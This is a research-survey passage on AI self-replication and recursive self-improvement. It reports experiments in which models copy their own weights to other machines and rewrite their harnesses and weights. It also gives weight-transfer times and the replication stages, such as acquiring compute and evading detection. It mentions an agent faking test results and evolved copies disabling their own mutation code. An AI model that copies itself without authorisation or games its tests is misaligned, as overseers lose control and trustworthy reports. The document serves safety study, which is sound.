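Copying well is a narrow skill, so Hintze also gave one line of models a task. He added 64 letters to the text. These letters control a simulated agent that has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The first version got 47.5% of the 80 trials right, about as well as chance. At each step the box scored the letters in 20 offspring and continued with the best one that could still reproduce. After 107 steps the agent got every trial right.

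The first text did not contain this solution, so a simple program led to a better one, which would be impossible if the objection about complexity were correct. The new information came from copying errors and from the scores. But the language models contributed little to the improvement, since an ordinary program that changed the letters at random, with the same scoring, improved about as quickly.

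### Why an exact copy improves nothing

Copying a large model's weights takes far less computation than training a new model for every generation, so Hintze tried a version in which children inherit the weights directly. Each model writes a program that copies the model's weights, changes a few of them at random and saves the result. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, again with the falling blocks task. The models started at 50% correct and on average reached only 57 to 60%. A random change to the weights was more likely to damage the copying program than to improve control of the agent. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out.

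Twelve other populations at that rate stopped changing. Nearly all of their working models had come to write a `#` in the middle of the line of code that alters the weights. In Python, this turns the rest of the line into a comment, so the line no longer did anything and every child had exactly its parent's weights. Because none of their children died of a harmful mutation, these models took over, independently in all 12 populations. Hintze tried to prevent this by excluding exact copies from reproduction, but then all 80 new populations died out.

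Hintze concludes that when an AI system copies its own weight file, the copy is exact and so has the same abilities and faults as the original, as does any copy of it. Because the copies don't differ, selecting among them can't produce an improvement. A thousand copies can do more work than one, but none of them does it better. Any improvement in a replacement therefore has to come from changing the copy.

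Hintze's experiments are weaker evidence about changes that a system makes for a reason. The model in Fan and colleagues' experiment chose which weights to edit, tested the results, and improved on the original. Hintze suggests that a model could copy its weights and then fine-tune the copy, but he did not test this.

### What has to be copied, and how long it takes

Besides the weights, the serving software and the harness, a working copy needs a configuration file that describes the layers, a tokeniser that converts text into tokens and back, and the libraries that the serving software uses. The files other than the weights are fairly small, and for an open model most of them are free to download.

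The size of a model's weights is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. At the usual two bytes (16 bits) each, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a speed that servers in data centres commonly reach, transferring them takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the sizes of the open models they tested for dangerous abilities. The table shows the calculated storage needs and shortest possible transfer times for five of them.

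| Model | Weights | Size at 2 bytes | Size at 1 byte | 1-byte version at 10 gigabits/s | 1-byte version at 100 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 22 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 80 billion | 160 GB | 80 GB | 64 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 230 billion | 460 GB | 230 GB | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| GLM-4.7 | 358 billion | 716 GB | 358 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
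| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

Hunyuan-A13B uses only 13 billion of its 80 billion weights for any one token, but different tokens use different weights, so a copy must include all of them. Liu and colleagues list no sizes for closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but even a model ten times the size of Kimi K2 would take little more than two hours to transfer at the faster speed.

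Running the copy is harder than moving it. A terabyte fits on an inexpensive disk, but the weights have to be in GPU memory to run at a useful speed. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a trillion one-byte weights need at least eight of them, with little memory left over for the conversations the model is processing. A system can therefore send its weights to many machines that could not run them.

### Models that copied themselves on request

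In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had made running copies of themselves. The researchers connected each model to software that let it type commands, read messages from other programs and report that it had finished. The software also prompted the model to plan three steps ahead. The instruction was to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

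In these trials the original and its copy ran on the same computer, which had eight GPUs and room for both. The researchers had first used two computers on a local network, with the models compressed to 4 bits, and a system had copied itself from one to the other. They then moved to a single isolated machine for safety. In another test they told the system to pass the instruction on to its copy, and this worked in at least some trials with each of the two models.

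The failures often came from the system's poor understanding of its own components. In three of its trials, Llama did not work out how to replicate. In some cases it did not recognise that a copy needs a running model server, and it either struggled with an unresponsive copy or started a dummy server in place of the model. In another failed trial, the system could not start the new server, suspected that the old one was interfering and shut it down. The old server was running the system's own model, so the trial ended.

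Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, followed this up by testing 32 models ten times each. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, a closed-off environment that behaves much like another computer. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The best, Mistral Large with 123 billion weights and Qwen2.5 32B, each succeeded in 70% of their trials. Qwen2.5 14B, small enough for a good home computer, succeeded in 30%, though elsewhere the paper gives 10% for a model with 14 billion weights.

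The systems had to work out the procedure for themselves. They also had to notice and install some software packages that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements. But they had a good deal of help:

- The instruction told them to replicate and gave the address and passkey of the service that provided the container.
- Their own folder contained the weights, the code of the harness and scripts for starting the model server.
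- The container already had a GPU and basic software.

Nobody stepped in after that, which is what the "no human intervention" of the title refers to.

A trial counted as a success if the new model server and the new harness were both running and the copy answered a greeting. Passing this test shows that the copy worked, but it is weak evidence that the copy was the same system, since a damaged or different model might also answer a greeting. Comparing the copied weight file with the original would have shown whether they matched. The container's single GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, while Mistral Large needs 246 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the model must have been compressed. A file name in the log of one trial includes "gptq", the name of a compression method.

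According to Pan and colleagues, earlier evaluations by OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested parts of the process and concluded that the companies' models posed little risk of self-replication. In those tests, a model had to install Mistral 7B, a small open model, rather than a copy of itself. Pan and colleagues object that this misses the main danger, because a true copy can copy itself again, while a weaker model may be unable to. They also suspect that the tests understated what the models could do, but the companies had not published enough about their harnesses to check this.

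More capable models succeeded more often. The success rate correlated at 0.69 with the model's score on LiveBench, a general test of ability, and no model that scored below 39 succeeded. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Liu and colleagues, also found that larger models in the same family replicated more often, with rates of 70 to 80% for models with 70 and 405 billion weights. Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B started far more copies than they needed, with over-scaling rates of 100% and 80%.

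### Tests of the separate skills

Outside a laboratory, an AI system would have to find a machine for its copy and get access to it. The Fudan researchers had largely arranged this in advance. RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers more of the process than the Fudan experiment did. It tests whether a model can obtain weights and computing power, install a copy and keep it running. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and another is to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

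The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks are simplified, and the institute considers models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

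A model can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four only 13% of the time. Real stages are not independent, and a model that can retry after a failure will do better. The Fudan trials gave the systems more help, but they are better evidence for copying as a whole because the systems had to finish everything in one attempt. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, also tests replication from start to finish in a controlled environment. The eight models tested succeeded on 65% of model-task combinations.

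Later tests went further. In May 2026 the research group Palisade showed AI agents putting working copies on other computers. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that closed models such as Claude launched an open Qwen model instead, because they had no access to their own weights. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes replication experiments that Anthropic reported in October 2026. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some of the security.

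Open models have been able to copy themselves from start to finish since 2024, given a suitable machine. The most capable closed models have the necessary skills, but in these tests they could not access their own weights. Outside the laboratory, a copy also needs a server that someone keeps paying for. The developer's own data centre already has the weights, GPUs and software in one place. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment built to run powerful models.

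## Rewriting the program around the model

The harness is the easiest part of an AI system to improve, because it is an ordinary program and language models are good at programming. Editing it requires no training run, and restarting it takes seconds, since the model server can keep running with the weights in memory. If an edit breaks something, the old version is easy to restore because it is a small text file.

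Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started from a harness of only 49 lines. In outline, it works like this:

```python
history = [instructions, task]
while True:
    reply = model(history)
    history.append(reply)
    if not reply.commands:
        break
    for command in reply.commands:
        history.append(run(command))
```

The loop repeats until a reply contains no commands. The last line has a weakness, because it adds a command's whole output to the conversation, however long it is. A careless search can print tens of millions of characters, which makes the next request too long for the model, and the task fails. A small edit fixes this by keeping only the first 20,000 characters:

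```python
        history.append(run(command)[:20000])
```

All four models that Xu tested made a change of this kind in their first round of editing.

### One full cycle

In Xu's experiment, the same model on the same harness both solves tasks and edits the harness. One cycle goes like this:

1. The agent (the model and its current harness) attempts 60 tasks from five benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with automatic grading. A separate outer program records every step and score.
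2. The outer program starts a new session of the same agent and asks it to improve its harness. The agent receives the harness's source code, the complete records of the 60 tasks, and notes from earlier rounds.
3. The agent decides what to read, edits the files and writes notes for the next round. It may add up to 500 lines in the first round, falling to 100 in the fifth.
4. The outer program checks that the agent changed only the harness and that the new version can get through a task with a stand-in for the model.
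5. If the new version passes, it attempts the next 60 tasks and then makes the next edit. Otherwise the old version stays and the agent tries again.

The session that edits the harness runs on the old version until it ends, and later sessions use the new one. This loop covers every step of replacement, but only for the harness. No person approves the edits, although Xu wrote the outer program and chose the tasks.

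After five rounds, Xu tested the harnesses on tasks that had not been used in the editing. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 55.7% to 60.6%, and GLM-5.3's from 53.8% to 59.0%. These scores were about level with those of Codex and Claude Code, the harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic engineers built. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gained 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Luna's edits to its own program lowered its score from 46.5% to 37.2%. The first edit deleted older parts of long conversations, sometimes including the user's request. Runs then took longer because the model was missing information. Luna wrongly attributed the longer runs to pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. The loop didn't compare each new version's score with the old one's, so each worse version replaced the previous one.

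### EURISKO

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves are much older than language models. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built EURISKO, a program whose heuristics, or rules of thumb, could change one another. It grew out of his earlier program AM, which discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to code in the language Lisp. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that this worked because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to one useful concept often produced another. But the same kinds of change to heuristics almost always produced useless rules.

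Lenat therefore split each heuristic into dozens of labelled fields, called slots, so that the heuristic would usually still make sense after a small change to one slot. EURISKO stored everything else the same way. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the example of an "Energy Gun" from a space-battle game, with a slot that classes it as both an offensive and a defensive weapon. Because heuristics had the same format as the things they were about, they could work on other heuristics. For instance, each heuristic had a quick test of whether it might apply and a slower, full test. In some heuristics that EURISKO wrote, the quick test took longer than the full one, and the program could detect and correct this.

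EURISKO's fleet designs won the national tournament of the game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. The program also came up with some new designs for three-dimensional microelectronic devices, according to Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. But during the Traveller runs, Lenat went through the results about every 12 hours of computing time, removed rules he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program.

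Explanations of why EURISKO stalled differ:

- **Programming skill.** Lenat had made the program's main control loop editable too, but letting EURISKO change it "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's inadequate grasp of programming and of how learning works.
- **General knowledge.** According to LessWrong, a website about rationality and AI, Lenat started his next project, Cyc, to supply EURISKO with general knowledge.
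- **Insight.** Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that EURISKO lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search.

Outsiders could not test these explanations on the original program, because its source code only turned up in Stanford's archives after Lenat died in 2023. Language models have a good deal of general knowledge, can program, and can often edit their own control code without breaking it. This fits the first two explanations but does not rule out the third, since models may also have more insight than EURISKO did.

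### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), a coding agent rewrote its own harness 80 times. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version tests each change instead, and keeps an archive of earlier versions.

The first agent had one tool for running commands and an editing tool that could only show or overwrite a whole file. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, then chooses one improvement and describes it as a programming job. The parent then makes this change to its own code. The resulting child attempts 10 test tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more and joins the archive.

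The choice of parent is random but favours agents that score well and have few children. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Dividing an agent's weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of choosing that agent. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Weak versions therefore still have a chance. This helped twice on the way to the best agent, when a version scored lower than its parent but led to better ones later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to this system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which extends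 the idea by taking into account how well an agent's descendants do.

The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific text. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. One edit made the agent try again if its proposed solution was empty or changed only test files.

On SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix real problems in Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open, human-designed agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly for testing. (In a separate experiment, an agent faked test results, which shows why the testing itself needs protection.)

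Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed. The table gives the best scores on the tasks used during the search, which is why the Polyglot score is higher than the one for the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
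| No archive, always edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row matters most for self-improvement. When the original agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so about 60% of the gain did not depend on better agents doing the editing. The remaining 11 points suggest that better agents helped, but the comparison is based on one run of each version, and the full system cost about twice as much to run.

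A more direct sign is that later versions were less likely to break the agents they produced. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. Even so, nearly half of the self-edits produced an agent that could not have continued the process.

### Letting the system change how it improves itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the instructions o1 followed to look for improvements. People had written these instructions for coding, and they worked poorly for anything else. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites the program, including its own code. The rewriting part starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

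On coding, the newer system did about as well as the earlier one, raising the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. It did much better at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and at writing reward functions, which score a simulated robot's movements so that the robot can learn.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
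| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting score for paper decisions exaggerates the gain, because the first agent answered in the wrong format and scored zero. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but they reached this level without anyone adapting them. They wrote a program to track scores across versions and a memory to store conclusions. In one note, a hyperagent recorded that an edit meant to make the paper reviewer less harsh had made it too lenient, with 94% of papers accepted. The next edit corrected this.

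Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting part had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents from finished runs on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the rewriting part and allowed it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original rewriting part typically achieved no gain, while the evolved one produced graders that agreed with human experts 63% of the time, starting from zero. Transferring only the rewriting part gave a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the part that does the task, so what carried over was mostly the ability to make improvements.

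This is the clearest evidence that a system rewriting its own harness can get better at improving harnesses. It is still some way from showing self-accelerating improvement, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the gain again came from fixing the answer format. Earlier experience gave hyperagents a head start in a longer test, in which the rewriting part could keep changing, but after 200 rounds they reached 64%, compared with 61% for those starting from scratch, a difference that could be chance. The model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

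### A test of the new version as the improver

The company Weco AI tested this more directly with AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day run in which AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites. It accepted a rewrite only if the new agent got the best score so far on hidden tests, with the same budget for each task. Seven passed, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the staff's agent. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted only two and four rewrites.

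In these runs, though, the staff's agent did all the rewriting, using a stronger model than the agents it was improving. Srikanth and colleagues therefore had the best agent from the first half of the run do the rewriting and compared it with the staff's agent, with three runs of 50 rounds each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the staff's. The new agent reached its score in about 20 rounds rather than 40, but they consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. The new agent was about as good at improving agents as the one that produced it, which is enough for the process to continue but not to accelerate.

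The four systems differ in what does the editing and in what a new version has to achieve:

| System | What edits the harness | A new version stays if |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's loop | the current version | it runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | a version from the archive, after o1 chooses the change | it can still edit code |
| Hyperagents | a version from the archive, which also chooses the change | it runs |
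| AIDE² | a separate agent, normally built by people | it has the best score so far |

### How far a better harness can go

In all four systems the model's weights stay the same, so a better harness can only make better use of what the model can already do. In Xu's results, almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from tasks that had previously crashed or run out of time, and its share of wrong answers did not fall. But more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously got wrong, so a harness can sometimes help a model reason its way to a better answer.

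Whether a gain carries over depends on whether the new model or task has the problem that the edit solved. On five benchmarks not used in the editing, GPT-5.6 Sol's new harness gained 12.5 points on average. Most of this came from one benchmark that involves searching a large collection of documents, where cutting off long outputs raised the score from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four was only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

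Transfer between models is just as uneven. Zhang and colleagues put other models into the best harnesses that the Darwin Gödel Machine had found:

| Benchmark | Model during the search | Model in the new test | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
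| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench harness helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than it helped the model that had written it, while the Polyglot harness hardly helped the Claude models. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), which compares harnesses for three models and eight programming languages, also finds that the best harness depends on the model and the task. A system that changes its model may therefore also have to rework its harness.

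*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent built on a fixed model gets diminishing returns as long as it chooses from a fixed set of possible changes, but that new tools can enlarge this set. Progress could then speed up again for a while, though the model would still eventually limit it. The paper proposes an experiment to test this hypothesis but does not carry it out.

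Changing both the model and the harness can improve an agent more than changing the harness alone. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a system that alternates between the two, with the agent proposing changes to its own harness. The system raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 61.0% to 69.5%, and across three coding benchmarks, alternating worked better than changing only the harness or only the model.

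## Changing the model's own weights

Changing the model itself, rather than its harness, requires changing its weights. A system can do this in two ways. In fine-tuning, it writes or selects text that a training program uses to compute new weights. In direct editing, it writes code that overwrites some of the weights without training. Researchers have edited weights by hand for several years, and in November 2026 several groups reported that language models can do it too.

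### Fine-tuning on text that the model writes

A model doesn't need to understand its own weights to change them through fine-tuning. It can choose the training data, and the gradient determines how much each weight changes.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system that also trains the model to write better training text. One test uses SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions about them. The model has to answer without the passage in front of it, so whatever it knows about the passage must be in its weights. One round goes like this:

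1. The model reads a passage and writes training text based on it. It can also choose settings for the training.
2. A fine-tuning program trains the model on this text.
3. The fine-tuned model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The score serves as a reward. Further training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to high scores.

The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly when fine-tuned on the passages themselves, and 47.0% when fine-tuned on text that it wrote after this training. The second score was also higher than the score from fine-tuning on text from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

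Step 4 makes the model better at preparing its own training, a skill that produces further improvements. But the model does not accumulate knowledge from one passage to the next, because SEAL discards the fine-tuned weights after each episode (Zhang and Li, 2026, *Recursive Self-Editing*). The method also needs a lot of computation, because the system has to fine-tune the model on each candidate text and test the result to find out whether the text was any good.

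Amazon's *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to fine-tune Nemotron, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion weights, for a public contest in solving logic puzzles. This work normally takes a research team weeks. Eight agents worked in parallel in each of four rounds. One provided an unchanged baseline to show how much scores vary by chance, and each of the others tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. The agents edited the training code, launched the runs, fixed failures and tested the results. Another agent then rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

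| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the contest's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system came eighth among about 4,000 entries. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, largely by training for equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The system then changed its own instructions so that the agents looked for changes that might raise the leaderboard score while lowering the internal one. Because the system checked the leaderboard after every round and used the scores to guide its work, the final 0.86 is not strictly a held-out result.

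The work took several weeks on clusters of H200 GPUs. People had first built and checked a workspace with the original model, the data preparation, and the code for training and testing, which the agents could not overwrite. Nobody intervened between this setup and the final submission.

Every round started from the original Nemotron weights. The recipe improved from round to round, as the system kept the settings that had worked and a list of ideas not worth trying again. This produced a model that was better at solving puzzles, but not a better agent for training models. Shi and colleagues have since run the same system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights, which shows that the loop can run at that size, but they had no human results to compare it with.

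### What weakening one direction does

To edit its own weights directly, a model has to turn an observation about its behaviour into new weight values. One common method is to weaken a direction.

Each layer passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next layer. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but they still have a length and a direction. Suppose the hidden states point further in some direction u in answers that never finish than in answers that do. Reducing how much a layer adds to the hidden state in this direction might help the model finish.

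The layer computes its output by multiplying its input by a matrix W. The edit replaces W with

W′ = W − a·u·uᵀ·W

Here u has length 1, uᵀ is the same list written as a row, and a is the share to remove. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, u = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 0.5:

```
W = | 4  1 |              uᵀ·W = ( 4  3 )
    | 2  3 |

a·u·uᵀ·W = | 1.2  0.9 |     W′ = | 2.8  0.1 |
           | 1.6  1.2 |          | 0.4  1.8 |
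```

For the input (1, 1), the original layer outputs (5, 5) and the edited layer outputs (2.9, 2.2). The part of the output along u, which is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, falls from 7 to 3.5. The part at right angles to u, which is 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second, is 1 in both cases. The edit changes all four numbers in the matrix, but for any input it only halves the part of the output along u and leaves the rest the same.

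One can find u by averaging the hidden states of unfinished answers and those of finished answers separately, then scaling the difference between the two averages to length 1.

### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

In early November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by changing its weights (summarised in Kundu, 2026, *Same Fix, Different Weights*). Astra could run the small model on practice problems up to 50 times. The small model failed mainly by repeating itself until it reached its length limit. Astra traced this to one direction that two of the layers write into the hidden state, and removed that direction from part of both layers' output matrices. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%,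 and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% with quite different edits. Claude changed the last stage of the network, where the model chooses its next token. It adjusted how likely the model was to write "Wait" or to end its thinking, and made the choice of tokens more random. The added randomness accounts for about a third of the gain, and a user could add much the same randomness by changing a sampling setting instead of the weights.

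Two very different edits both worked, which suggests that the fault was easy to fix. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) relays a critic's point that the gain came from stopping the loops, not from better mathematics. Neither Astra nor Claude managed to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, which supports the critic's point.

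Goworek and colleagues also doubt that weight editing will help much with recursive self-improvement, since running a frontier model to write weights may cost more than training the small model from scratch. This is a good objection for the tiny game-playing networks that Astra also wrote in the MIT experiments, but a weaker one for language models. All ten of Kundu's experiments together cost $83.38 in Claude fees, far less than training even a model like Qwen3.5-0.8B from scratch would cost. A short fine-tuning would be a fairer comparison, and it might fix the loops just as cheaply.

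### A 27-billion-weight model edits itself

Astra was a strong model repairing a weak one, so it was not replacing itself. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B worked on its own weights without help from a stronger model. In its final form, a session went like this:

1. The unedited model answers 256 practice problems. It then receives the graded answers, with a summary of how it fails.
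2. In each turn, the model writes a few sentences of reasoning and takes one action. It can run code on the weights, read its hidden states on chosen texts, or answer practice problems with and without its current edit.
3. When the model has an edit it wants to keep, the framework tests it on 256 reserved problems that the model cannot read.
4. The model sees the result and either submits the edit or withdraws it.

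The framework blocked gradients. It also blocked changes to the last stage of the network and edits that only rescale a whole tensor, so the model could not simply make its choice of tokens more random, as Claude had done.

An earlier session without the check in step 3 shows how the model worked. With a tight length limit, 80.5% of its practice answers did not finish, but 96% of those that finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it had trouble stopping. It compared the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers and edited the late layers, where they differed most, but its tests showed that this made results worse. It then moved to layer 8, estimated the direction from 20 answers of each kind, and removed 5% of it from two matrices. This edit did better than the original weights in all three of the model's own tests, but it raised accuracy on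 the 490 unseen problems only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with the check. The model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five sessions.

| Session | Edit | Decision | Accuracy on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | raised numbers that affect how fast a layer forgets earlier text, in 7 layers | submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | reversed what the last layer writes in one direction and made it four times as strong (a = 5 in the formula above) | submitted | 61.3% |
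| 3, 4 and 7 | kept none | withdrew | – |
| 5 and 6 | changed how fast some layers forget | withdrew after the check | – |
| 8 | raised the same numbers as session 1, by less, in 48 layers | submitted | 63.8% |

Session 1's gain could be chance, but the gains from sessions 2 and 8 are too large for that. Both of these edits helped the model finish more answers, as the share that hit the length limit fell from 33.6% to 28.8% with session 2's edit and to 26.1% with session 8's. So the 27B model improved in much the same way as the small one, though it started from a far higher score and had less to gain.

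### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit may fail to improve a healthy model because no simple edit would have helped. Fan and colleagues gave the model a task that certainly had a solution, which was to repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise and told the model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. The undamaged model did the reasoning but could see only the damaged copy through its tools.

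After several wrong guesses, the model compared the largest weight with the median weight in each layer's output matrices. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 times the median in the others. The model then capped all weights in the damaged matrix and 19 others at 15 times the median. This edit brought the copy back to 33%. The model had tested the edit only on text, but it also raised accuracy across six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

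The model would have done better if it had changed only the damaged matrix. When the researchers applied that change alone, the copy solved 55% of the problems, close to the original's 58.5%. The changes to the 19 healthy matrices therefore lowered the score by 22 percentage points. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight editing, also concludes that models lack the precision to fix one fault without causing others.

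Three smaller models from the same family had the same tools and got nowhere:

- **2 billion weights.** About nine in ten of its pieces of code failed when it worked on its own weights, and it made no edit.
- **4 billion weights.** It relied on guesses such as adding random noise. In all 17 of its tests the edited version solved nothing, while the original solved 40 to 50% of the problems. It went on adding changes anyway, to as many as 240 tensors, and withdrew them only at the end.
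- **9 billion weights.** It also added noise, but tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no test could reveal a loss. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

None of the three repaired its damaged copy. Fan and colleagues conclude that the larger model mainly added the experiments around the edit. It took measurements before changing anything and acted on the results.

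### Understanding or luck

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may raise a test score by trying edits until one works, without understanding the weights. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested for this by comparing a model's edits with random ones.

Their model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, was the one Astra had edited, but this time it edited itself. It is smaller than the 2-billion-weight model that made no edit, but its job was much easier because it did not have to write programs to analyse its weights. It picked one or two tensors from a list of 318, saw some of their values and statistics, and chose an operation, such as setting a block of numbers to zero or scaling it. The software forced each proposal into a valid format. An outer program applied the edit to a copy of the model and kept it if the copy solved more practice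 problems. The edited model then answered the problems and proposed the next edit.

The best runs, out of many, raised accuracy from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. In one of the best runs, a model reached 24.2% on MATH-500 after a change to just 16 numbers. In runs that the researchers had chosen in advance, the average gains were smaller, at 24.7 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

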